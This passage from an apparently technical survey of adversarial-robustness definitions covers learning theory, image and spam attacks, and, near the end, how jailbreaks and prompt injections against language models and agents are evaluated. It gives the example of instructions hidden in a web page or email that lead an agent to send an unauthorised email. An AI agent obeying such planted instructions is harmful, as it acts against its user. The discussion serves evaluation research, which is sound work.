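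Suppose the adversary may flip 10 bits. The target is a conjunction on either the first 20 bits or the next 20, and it requires a particular value for each of them. There are 2²⁰ conjunctions on each group of bits, and any string satisfies exactly one from each group. When a string has label 0, the learner can rule out only those two, as if it were guessing a password of 20 binary digits. This is true whether the string is a random example or a query, and however far the query is from the random examples.

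With 100,000 examples and 100,000 queries, the learner can rule out at most 38% of the pairs made up of one conjunction from each group. So there is at least a 62% chance that both conjunctions in a random pair output 0 on everything the learner has seen. As in the monotone case, the two have an error-region risk of about 83% against each other. The learner's expected risk is therefore at least 0.62 · 0.83/2, or about 26%. Without queries, the same argument gives about 34%.

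Gourdeau and colleagues show that 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) local label queries are not enough to robustly learn conjunctions when the adversary's budget ρ is between 2 and n/4. So the largest budget a learner can handle with polynomially many examples and queries is still of order log n. The lower bound also applies to decision lists and halfspaces, which contain the conjunctions. The argument does not work for monotone conjunctions, because there is only one of them on any given set of bits, and the paper leaves open how much local label queries help there.

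### Asking whether the hypothesis agrees with the target

A local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits a hypothesis and one of its examples x, and an oracle reports whether the hypothesis and the target agree on every string within distance λ of x. If not, it returns one where they differ.

Equivalence queries improve on label queries most clearly when the target outputs 1 on a single string. Suppose every data point is the string of 100 zeros, and the target's one positive string is within five bit flips of it. A learner with label queries has to search among about 79 million strings. With an equivalence query, it submits the always-0 function and receives the positive string as a counterexample.

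The query radius must be at least as large as the adversary's budget. Suppose the adversary can flip three bits but queries reach only two flips from the data. The data are again all zeros, and the target is either the conjunction of the first three bits or that of the first four. Both output 0 on every string with at most two ones, so every query gets the same answer for both. But the adversary can flip the first three bits to get 1110…0, where only the shorter conjunction outputs 1. The expected risk is at least 1/2, regardless of the number of examples and queries. Gourdeau and colleagues prove the same for any class with two functions that agree throughout some ball of the query radius and disagree elsewhere.

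When the query radius equals the budget, the learner can now find a hypothesis that agrees with the target throughout the ball around every training example. Such a hypothesis always exists, because the target is one. The standard counting argument for finite classes then applies to error-region risk, so the number of examples that is enough for ordinary learning is also enough here, whatever the distribution and the budget. For monotone conjunctions on 100 bits, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that number is again 7,232.

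The learner for conjunctions is a variant of FIND-S. For the monotone case it works like this:

1. Run FIND-S on the sample.
2. For each example x, ask whether the hypothesis agrees with the target in the ball around x.
3. If the oracle returns a string z where they differ, drop every variable whose bit is 0 in z, and ask again about x.

As with FIND-S, the hypothesis can err only by outputting 0 where the target outputs 1. Each counterexample is therefore a positive example, and it removes at least one variable. There can be at most n counterexamples in total. Once the hypothesis agrees with the target in a ball, later changes cannot spoil the agreement, because they only remove variables that the target does not contain. The learner needs at most m + n queries, or 7,332 in the example. (For conjunctions that can also require zeros, the limit is m + 2n.)

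Without queries, 100,000 random examples were too few against 10 flips, even under the uniform distribution. Queries help because the oracle supplies positive examples of long conjunctions, which a random sample almost never contains.

For other classes, Gourdeau and colleagues use online learning, in which a learner predicts one label at a time and then sees the correct label. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes the best such learner can be forced to make. The bounds below leave out constant factors, and m is the number of examples in the same row.

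| Class | Random examples | Equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | (n + log(1/δ))/ε | m + 2n |
| Any finite class C | (log\|C\| + log(1/δ))/ε | m times the Littlestone dimension |
| Halfspaces on bit strings, with integer weights of total size at most W | (n + min(n, W) · log(W + n) + log(1/δ))/ε | m · W² · log n |
| Halfspaces on real-valued inputs, with limited adversary precision τ | (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε | m · B²/τ² |

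In the last row, B bounds the length of all inputs, including altered ones. The limit on precision is necessary because the Littlestone dimension is infinite even for thresholds on a line. Whatever threshold the learner proposes, the oracle can return a counterexample closer to the true one, so the learner can keep making mistakes forever. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore allow a counterexample only if the hypothesis and the target disagree everywhere within distance τ of it. For thresholds between 0 and 1 with τ = 0.001, the learner then makes at most eight mistakes per example.

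This restriction can also make a problem trivial. A parity function's label changes whenever a relevant bit flips, so on bit strings an adversary with precision 1 can never produce a valid counterexample.

In practice, an attack program could serve as the oracle if it can find strings that the hypothesis actually mislabels. Gourdeau and colleagues see this as a form of adversarial training. But someone has to supply the true labels of the strings it finds, and a failed attack does not prove that the hypothesis agrees with the target function. People can label an altered photograph much more easily than they can confirm that a classifier is right about every alteration within the budget.

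### Can a program evaluate the loss?

On bit strings, a program can evaluate either loss by trying every string in the ball, though for error-region loss it must be able to query the labels. With infinitely many possible inputs, the search may never end. If the inputs are rational numbers, for instance, a program can search for a point where the hypothesis and the target disagree, but it will run forever if there is none.

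*On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) studies learning under constant-in-the-ball risk, requiring only that the learner and its hypothesis be computer programs that always finish, however slowly. The inputs are natural numbers, and a program can decide whether the adversary may turn one given number into another.

It turns out that a class can be learnable by a program in the ordinary sense, and robustly learnable if computability is ignored, yet not robustly learnable by any program. The proof uses the fact that no program can decide for every statement of first-order logic whether it has a proof, although checking a given proof is easy. For each statement, the construction uses three inputs:

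| Input | Label | Probability | What the adversary can turn it into |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | Any number that stands for a proof of anything |
| B | 1 | 1/6 | Nothing else |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | B, or any number that stands for a proof of this statement |

If the statement has no proof, C conflicts only with B. The best strategy is to accept errors on B and answer 0 there, for a risk of 1/6. If the statement has a proof, C also conflicts with A, and the best strategy is to accept errors on C and answer 1 at B, for a risk of 1/3. In either case, choosing the other answer at B adds at least 1/6 to the risk. A learner that reliably came within less than 1/6 of the best risk could therefore be used to determine whether the statement has a proof, which no program can do for every statement.

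One might expect learning to be possible exactly when a program can evaluate the loss. Gourdeau and colleagues show that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient:

- **Not necessary.** In one class, evaluating the loss of some hypotheses would require deciding whether a statement has a proof beyond a certain point in a list. But a simpler group of hypotheses, whose loss is easy to evaluate, always includes one that is as good as any in the class. The learner can ignore the rest.
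- **Not sufficient.** In another class, evaluating a hypothesis only requires running some program for a fixed number of steps. Finding the best hypothesis requires knowing whether the program ever halts, which is undecidable. No program that must choose its hypothesis from the class can learn it in the agnostic setting.

These obstacles occur only when the adversary has infinitely many options, so they do not arise on bit strings, where every ball is finite. Even on bit strings, a learning problem that a program can solve in principle may take far too long to solve.

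### A hardness result that holds under both definitions

The number of examples needed depends heavily on the definition of risk, but Gourdeau and colleagues also proved a limit on computing time that holds under both error-region and constant-in-the-ball risk. They convert any class of functions on n bits that no fast algorithm can learn in the ordinary sense into a problem that is trivial to learn without an adversary but hard to learn with one.

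For an adversary who can flip k bits, the construction rewrites each input x so that every bit appears 2k + 1 times and a final bit gives the label c(x). With k = 1, an input 10 with label 1 becomes 111 000 1. The new target takes the majority of each block of copies, applies c to the result, and ignores the final bit.

Without an adversary, a learner can output the final bit and always be right. But an adversary can flip that bit, and then this hypothesis is always wrong. The adversary cannot change the majority in any block, however, because that takes at least k + 1 flips. The true label is therefore constant in the ball around every input that can occur, which makes error-region and constant-in-the-ball risk equal. Label-preserving risk equals them too, so the result covers it as well. (A constant function still has a prediction-change risk of 0.)

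Now suppose that a fast algorithm could learn the new problem robustly. It would also give a fast way to learn C:

1. Take labelled examples from C and rewrite each in the new form. This is possible because the label that goes in the final bit is known.
2. Run the robust learner on the rewritten examples.
3. To classify a new input x, copy its bits in the same way, put a random value in the final bit, and apply the learned hypothesis.

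The final bit may be wrong, but the adversary could have flipped it, so a robust hypothesis must still classify the input correctly. The hypothesis's error on C is therefore at most its adversarial risk on the new problem. No fast algorithm can learn C, so none can learn the new problem robustly.

With unlimited computing time, a learner could find a good hypothesis for C and apply it to the block majorities, using no more examples than learning C takes, whatever k is. The difficulty therefore does not come from a shortage of data. Label queries would not necessarily help either, because if C is hard to learn even with them, so is the new problem.

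The idea of hiding the label in the input comes from Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who had proved a similar result for constant-in-the-ball risk and a restricted type of learning algorithm. Gourdeau and colleagues assume only that some class is hard to learn on average, which is no stronger than the standard assumptions behind cryptography. The problems they construct are artificial, because real data rarely include a single fragile bit that reveals the label. The result shows that some problems with a slow robust learner have no fast one, but it does not show that any particular natural class is hard.

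## Which definition fits which real threat

Suppose a clinic's software flags every patient whose temperature is 38 °C or higher, and one patient's reading rises from 37.8 to 38.2. If the patient has become warmer, the software should flag the new reading. If the thermometer has drifted and the patient is no warmer, the software should still not flag the patient, because there is no fever. The readings are identical in both cases, so what counts as a failure depends on what caused the change and what the clinic wants to know.

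The right definition depends on whether patients' temperatures change or the thermometer is wrong. Suppose temperatures are uniformly distributed between 36 and 40 °C, fever starts at 38 °C, and either the temperature or the reading can shift by up to 0.5 °C. The correct rule, with its threshold at 38 °C, has an error-region risk of 0 and a constant-in-the-ball risk of 25%, because a quarter of temperatures lie within 0.5 °C of the threshold. A faulty rule with its threshold at 38.4 °C has an error-region risk of 35% but the same constant-in-the-ball risk. If patients' temperatures change, the clinic needs error-region risk, which distinguishes the two rules. If the thermometer is wrong, constant-in-the-ball risk fits, and the rules have the same worst-case error rate, though the faulty one misses more fevers and raises fewer false alarms.

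The choice of definition therefore depends on whether the adversary can alter an input enough to change its true label and, if so, whether the defender wants the old label or the new one.

- If the label cannot change, error-region, constant-in-the-ball and label-preserving risk agree, and constant-in-the-ball risk is the easiest to estimate.
- If it can change and the defender wants the new label, error-region risk fits.
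- If it can change and the defender wants the old label, constant-in-the-ball risk fits.
- If an attacker would defeat their own purpose by changing the label, label-preserving risk fits.

Prediction-change risk ignores the true label, so it cannot answer the question and is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

### Image noise too small to see

Researchers assume that invisible noise never changes the true label. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) offers some support. In four image datasets, images with different labels were more than twice as far apart as the usual budget, apart from a few noisy or duplicate images. In SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the smallest gap was 0.094 of the pixel range after three of the 73,257 images were removed, and the budget was 0.031, or 8/255. The balls around images with different labels therefore don't overlap, so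 some classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0 on these images. But we can't tell from the gap between two photographs what an altered image between them looks like to a person.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a standard set of attacks at 8/255, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that fooled it. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave its original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer matched their labels. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

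About 7% of the test set was invalid, and excluding those images raises the network's score to 79.49%. If people correctly classified every image the network did, they would average 90.46% on the full altered set. That figure is based on three people who worked on the project, and it doesn't show how well people would withstand attacks aimed at them, because these attacks targeted the network.

Constant-in-the-ball risk is still a good approximation here, but it becomes less accurate as networks improve. Meaningless noise can fool a fragile network, while a robust one fails mainly when the noise starts to resemble something else. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes this in a classifier that combines predictions at several resolutions. Most of a lecture audience agreed with the classifier that an altered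 image of a house was a road and an altered image of the sea was a mountain, although neither change exceeded 8/255. The audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of labels, so the demonstration doesn't show how often this happens.

Fort also found that an earlier evaluation, which reported near-zero accuracy for the same defence, had let changes build up over 20 rounds to as much as 160/255. With the budget enforced and a stronger version of the defence, accuracy was above 20% on a dataset with 100 classes. An evaluator therefore has to check the size of the final change under any definition.

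### Whether attackers need to hide their changes

The definitions agree when an attacker can change an image's pixels only slightly, but real attackers seldom face that limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed more than fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only by a small amount. It found no convincing example of a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes.

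The best-known candidate for a real threat was a stop sign altered to mislead self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Designers already have to cope with missing signs. An attacker can also try unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary images make this easier.

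Pixel distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is barely visible but changes many pixel values a lot. To show what a budget leaves out, Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that nobody had yet broken within its budget of 0.3, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The classifier failed every time they altered only the background. Drawing random lines across the image caused an error after a median of six tries.

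Much of the research on small budgets cites security as its motive, but not everyone meant these budgets to describe real attackers. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, had helped introduce them as a toy problem that would be easy to score. A model also cannot be robust to larger changes unless it is robust to small ones.

Goodfellow also disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness, and proposed estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a robust model beat an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind supplied at least 7.1% of inputs. In the example with one strong and 10,000 weak features, the threshold was about 5%.

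Ballot tampering may come closer to requiring invisible changes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a ballot. Someone who tampers with printed ballots has good reason to hide the changes from voters and officials. The changes were imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255, so the usual image budget suits this threat.

### Image changes large enough to alter the label

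*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies perturbation budgets large enough to turn one handwritten digit into another. A classifier can then fail by being over-sensitive, changing its answer when people still see the same digit, or over-stable, keeping its answer when people see a different one.

Error-region risk counts both over-sensitivity and over-stability as failures. Constant-in-the-ball risk counts over-sensitivity as a failure but treats over-stability as success. Label-preserving risk does not count over-stability as a failure either, because it excludes every alteration that changes the true label.

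The researchers produced their altered digits without reference to any classifier:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8. Search the training images of other digits, after small rotations, shifts and changes of size, for one whose pixels are close to it.
2. If the budget limits how many pixels may change, group the differing pixels into clusters and try every combination of clusters. Keep the candidate that an image-generating network rates as most convincing. This step halves the number of changed pixels on average.
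3. If the budget limits how far each pixel may change, move every pixel towards the other digit as far as the budget allows.

One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

| Alteration | Digits whose label changed for people |
|---|---|
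| None | 0% |
| About 25 of the 784 pixels, by program | 55% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then compared the classifiers' answers with the new human labels, but only on digits whose label had changed. The next table gives the results for a budget of 0.3 per pixel. Its middle column shows the usual measure of robustness, accuracy against the original labels under attacks aimed at each classifier.

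| Classifier | Matches original labels under attack | Matches people's new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| Binary-ABS, which compares an image with a learned model of each digit | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

The ranking in the last column is the reverse of the usual one, though it rests on only about 20 images. In a series of networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, those with larger budgets also agreed with people less often about the altered digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

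Certification does not help, because a certificate guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same. Huan Zhang and colleagues had certified that a network would give the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answer matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its answer matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

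### Why no single radius works

The trade-off also has a short proof. Let r be the distance from an image to the nearest image with a different true label, and suppose that some image with the same label lies further away than r. Now choose a radius within which the classifier must not change its answer:

- If the radius is smaller than r, the requirement does not cover the more distant image with the same label, so the classifier may still be over-sensitive.
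- If the radius is larger than r, the ball contains the image with the different label, and a classifier that obeys the requirement gets that image wrong.

Photographs have this property, as the rose hip example showed. In another photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the pixels by the same total amount as adding random noise too faint to see.

Switching to a better measure of distance would not easily solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as solving the whole classification problem. With such a distance, one could classify every image correctly by keeping one example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

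This leaves the question of why training data allow a classifier to become over-stable. Their explanation uses a simple artificial problem:

- The first feature is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label.
- The second feature is 1 or −1. In the collected data it has the same sign as the label 99% of the time, although the two are almost unrelated in the wider world.
- The adversary can shift each feature by up to 0.99.

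A classifier that uses only the second feature never changes its answer, since the adversary cannot change that feature's sign. Its constant-in-the-ball risk and its label-preserving risk are both 1%. But the adversary can always change the sign of the first feature, and the true label with it, so the error-region risk is 100%. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is like the second feature. It helps identify an 8 in the dataset, and small changes hardly affect it, but it doesn't define an 8.

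### Later attempts to avoid both failures

Training on both kinds of altered image is one way to reduce both failures. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on 100 images for each kind of alteration.

| Training | Accuracy under noise that keeps the label | Accuracy on digits whose label changed |
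|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80.0% |
| On noise | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| On both at once | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both gives worse results on each measure than the better of the two specialised networks. Ten people labelled the 500 altered training digits, and the majority answer became the label. When Rauter and colleagues instead kept the label of the starting digit, as constant-in-the-ball risk does, further training cut the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

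For photographs, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, divide the perturbation ball according to what people see. On CIFAR-10, images look unchanged at a budget of 8/255. At 16/255 some look unchanged and others partly resemble another class, and at 32/255 many clearly show another class. They argue that a classifier should ideally change its answer exactly when people do, with no requirement on images people cannot name. This amounts to error-region risk with the unrecognisable images left out.

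Ordinary adversarial training ignores these differences and loses accuracy as a result. When one standard method was trained at 16/255 instead of 8/255, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.12% to 64.93%. Addepalli and colleagues could not ask people about every image during training, so they used two substitutes. They used a learned measure of visual similarity to help produce changes that keep the label, and the network's own prediction on strongly altered images in place of a human answer. Their method did better than existing defences at both 8/255 and 16/255. However, the second substitute assumes that the network already classifies these images as people would, which is what the training is supposed to achieve.

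Large changes that keep the label are also a separate difficulty. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) overlaid visible geometric patterns on photographs. Six people recognised more than 93% of the photographs at every level of difficulty, while the accuracy of several networks fell sharply from the easiest level onwards. An adversarially trained network held up much better. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it was still an open question in July 2026 whether robustness to small changes generally carries over to large ones that keep the label.

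### Spam and malware

A spammer wants the altered message to remain spam. Deleting the advertisement would get the message past the filter, but the filter would then be right to let it through. Constant-in-the-ball risk would count this correct decision as a failure. Label-preserving risk counts only messages that still carry the advertisement and that the filter classifies as harmless.

Two adjustments are necessary, however. The first is to average only over malicious inputs, since legitimate senders are not attacking the filter. Recall the filter that should flag messages with 20 particular features but requires all 100. Its label-preserving risk over all messages is about one in a million, because spam is that rare under the uniform distribution. Among messages that really are spam, it misses practically all of them, with or without an adversary. (This is a direct calculation.)

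The second adjustment replaces the ball of small perturbations with all alterations that keep the advertisement readable or the program working. Spammers write messages from scratch, and malware authors control the whole file. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would start from a randomly chosen malicious file and change only a little of it. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can likewise crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it.

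With so much freedom, the attacker can almost always find something that passes. The label-preserving risk is then close to 1 for every imperfect filter, so it doesn't show which filter is better. The effort an attack takes and the harm a mistake does are more informative. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that D. Sculley and colleagues designed to resist deliberate misspellings, which spammers were using at the time. The filter could still make errors in the worst case, but it made a common attack less effective. Some mistakes also do more harm than others, and blocking an important email is worse than letting one piece of spam through.

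To estimate this risk, an evaluator has to know which alterations keep the content malicious. A program can often test this for malware by running the altered file in isolation, but someone has to read the message to check spam.

### Distorted transcripts and disguises

In other cases the defender wants the original label even though the alteration has changed the input's meaning. Suppose a customer tells a bank's telephone system not to transfer some money, and noise removes the word "not" from the transcript. A classifier that labels the transcript as an instruction to transfer the money reads the words correctly but gets the customer's request wrong. Constant-in-the-ball risk counts this as a failure, but error-region and label-preserving risk don't, because the true label of the altered text has changed.

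Disguises work the same way. Gilmer and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that should keep a group of people out of a building. If one of them wears a convincing mask, people would say the camera image shows somebody else, but the operator wants to know who is behind the mask. Asking people to label the altered image, which was the remedy for handwritten digits, would therefore give the wrong answer here.

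If two opposite instructions can produce the same transcript, every classifier has some risk. A sensible system would ask the customer to repeat the instruction, but the formula has no separate penalty for asking.

The original labels are usually available, because whoever collected the data knew what the customer wanted or who the person was. Finding out which distortions occur is harder. A pixel budget from an image benchmark does not show which words a microphone loses. The evaluator needs recordings of the same event from both a reliable instrument and the one in use.

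### Records whose real changes matter

Sometimes a record changes because the thing it describes has changed, as when a patient's temperature rises or a blood test result crosses the treatment threshold. The defender then wants the classifier to give the new label. A classifier that ignores the change is over-stable, and only error-region risk counts this as a failure.

Programs that detect changes between satellite images of the same place face similar demands. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of error under attack: hiding a real change, inventing one, and reporting the wrong type of change. It recommends publishing error counts alongside the overall score. Separating these errors is also useful for medical records, where missing a deterioration and raising a false alarm have different consequences.

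Estimating the risk requires the correct answer for every record within reach. This is easy if the correct rule is an explicit threshold. If the label is a doctor's diagnosis, someone has to diagnose hypothetical patients. Some of these patients could not exist, because a program that changes one measurement but not related ones can produce a medically impossible combination. Comparing real records of the same patient at different times avoids this, but it shows typical changes rather than the worst ones. The alternative is to assume that the correct rule belongs to a known class and learn it almost exactly.

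The cause of the change matters more than the type of record. If a patient or clerk falsifies a measurement, the defender wants the original label, as with the employee's working hours.

### Rewording text for a language model

Text has no equivalent of invisible noise. Removing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase may preserve the meaning while changing every word. Someone therefore has to judge whether each altered text still has the same correct answer.

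*EST-PRM* (2026) tests process reward models, which score the individual steps of a language model's reasoning, by altering the reasoning in ways meant to keep it valid. Three graduate researchers checked a sample of 500 altered chains without knowing the type of alteration or the model's score. Their agreement was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one type of alteration, 99.2% of the chains kept their final answer and 96.4% kept valid reasoning. The evaluation discarded invalid chains, leaving 4,687 of 5,000.

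Discarding those chains turns the test into an estimate of label-preserving risk. The test cannot detect over-stability, because it leaves out the cases in which the right answer changed. Kaushik and colleagues created such cases by having people make the fewest edits that would change a document's label. A good classifier should change its answer on the edited version.

Requests for harmful content fit none of the four formulas well. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, observe that turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, so image researchers have to limit the attacker to a ball around the original image. A model should never produce instructions for a weapon, whatever the input, so there is no original input to put a ball around. The closest formula is error-region risk with every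 possible text within the attacker's reach, which makes the risk 1 if any prompt succeeds.

The difficulty is to decide what counts as success. Rando and colleagues point out that harm has no formal definition. Early evaluations searched the output for particular phrases, and later ones ask a second language model to act as judge. They list several faults in such judges:

- Many count any answer that is not a refusal as harmful, even if its content is harmless.
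- Attackers can fool the judge as well as the model.
- If a defence uses a filter similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly while missing the same cases that the judge misses.

People are not a perfect standard either, because non-experts cannot easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Evaluators can at least measure the judge's errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) compares six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. It reports false alarms separately from missed harms, which matters because a judge that labels every answer harmful would miss no harmful ones.

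A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe by this measure but useless, like the classifier that always outputs 0. Rando and colleagues therefore want evaluations to measure usefulness too, which also depends on the user and the task. Some researchers argue that harmful requests are an easier problem than altered images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is still hard to define which outputs to forbid.

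It is easier to tell whether an attack succeeded when the model acts as an agent. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. If the attacker wants the agent to send an unauthorised email, an evaluator can check whether it sent one. Rando and colleagues note that such tests need a realistic environment, which is expensive to build, so many studies simulate one and fall back on a language model to judge the outcome.

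The user's request determines the correct action, so constant-in-the-ball risk is the natural model for hidden instructions. It does not suit every change to the text, because some changes should affect what the agent does. If an email gives a new time for a meeting, for example, the agent should use it. The evaluator has to decide which parts of the text may legitimately affect the agent's answer.

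The table matches each threat to a definition.

| Threat | What happens to the true label | Fitting definition | What the evaluator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible image noise | Almost never changes | Constant-in-the-ball; the others nearly agree | Original labels and the budget, plus a human check of images that fool the classifier |
| Visible image changes | Sometimes changes, and the defender wants the new label | Error-region | People's labels for altered images, including "unrecognisable" |
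| Spam and malware | The attacker keeps it malicious | Label-preserving, over malicious inputs only | Which alterations keep the content working, and what they cost the attacker |
| Distorted sensor or transcript, disguise | May seem to change, but the defender wants the original | Constant-in-the-ball | Original labels and the distortions that really occur |
| Medical or other records that really change | Changes, and the defender wants the new label | Error-region | The correct answer for every record within reach, or a class of rules that contains the target |
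| Reworded text with a definite answer | Depends on the wording | Label-preserving; error-region if the test includes changes of meaning | Human judgement of whether each rewording keeps the answer |
| Requests for harmful content | The original input is irrelevant | Closest to error-region, with no limit on the input | A working definition of harm and a judge whose errors are known |
| Instructions hidden in text that an agent reads | The user's request determines it | Constant-in-the-ball | The user's task, the agent's actions, and which parts of the text may affect them |
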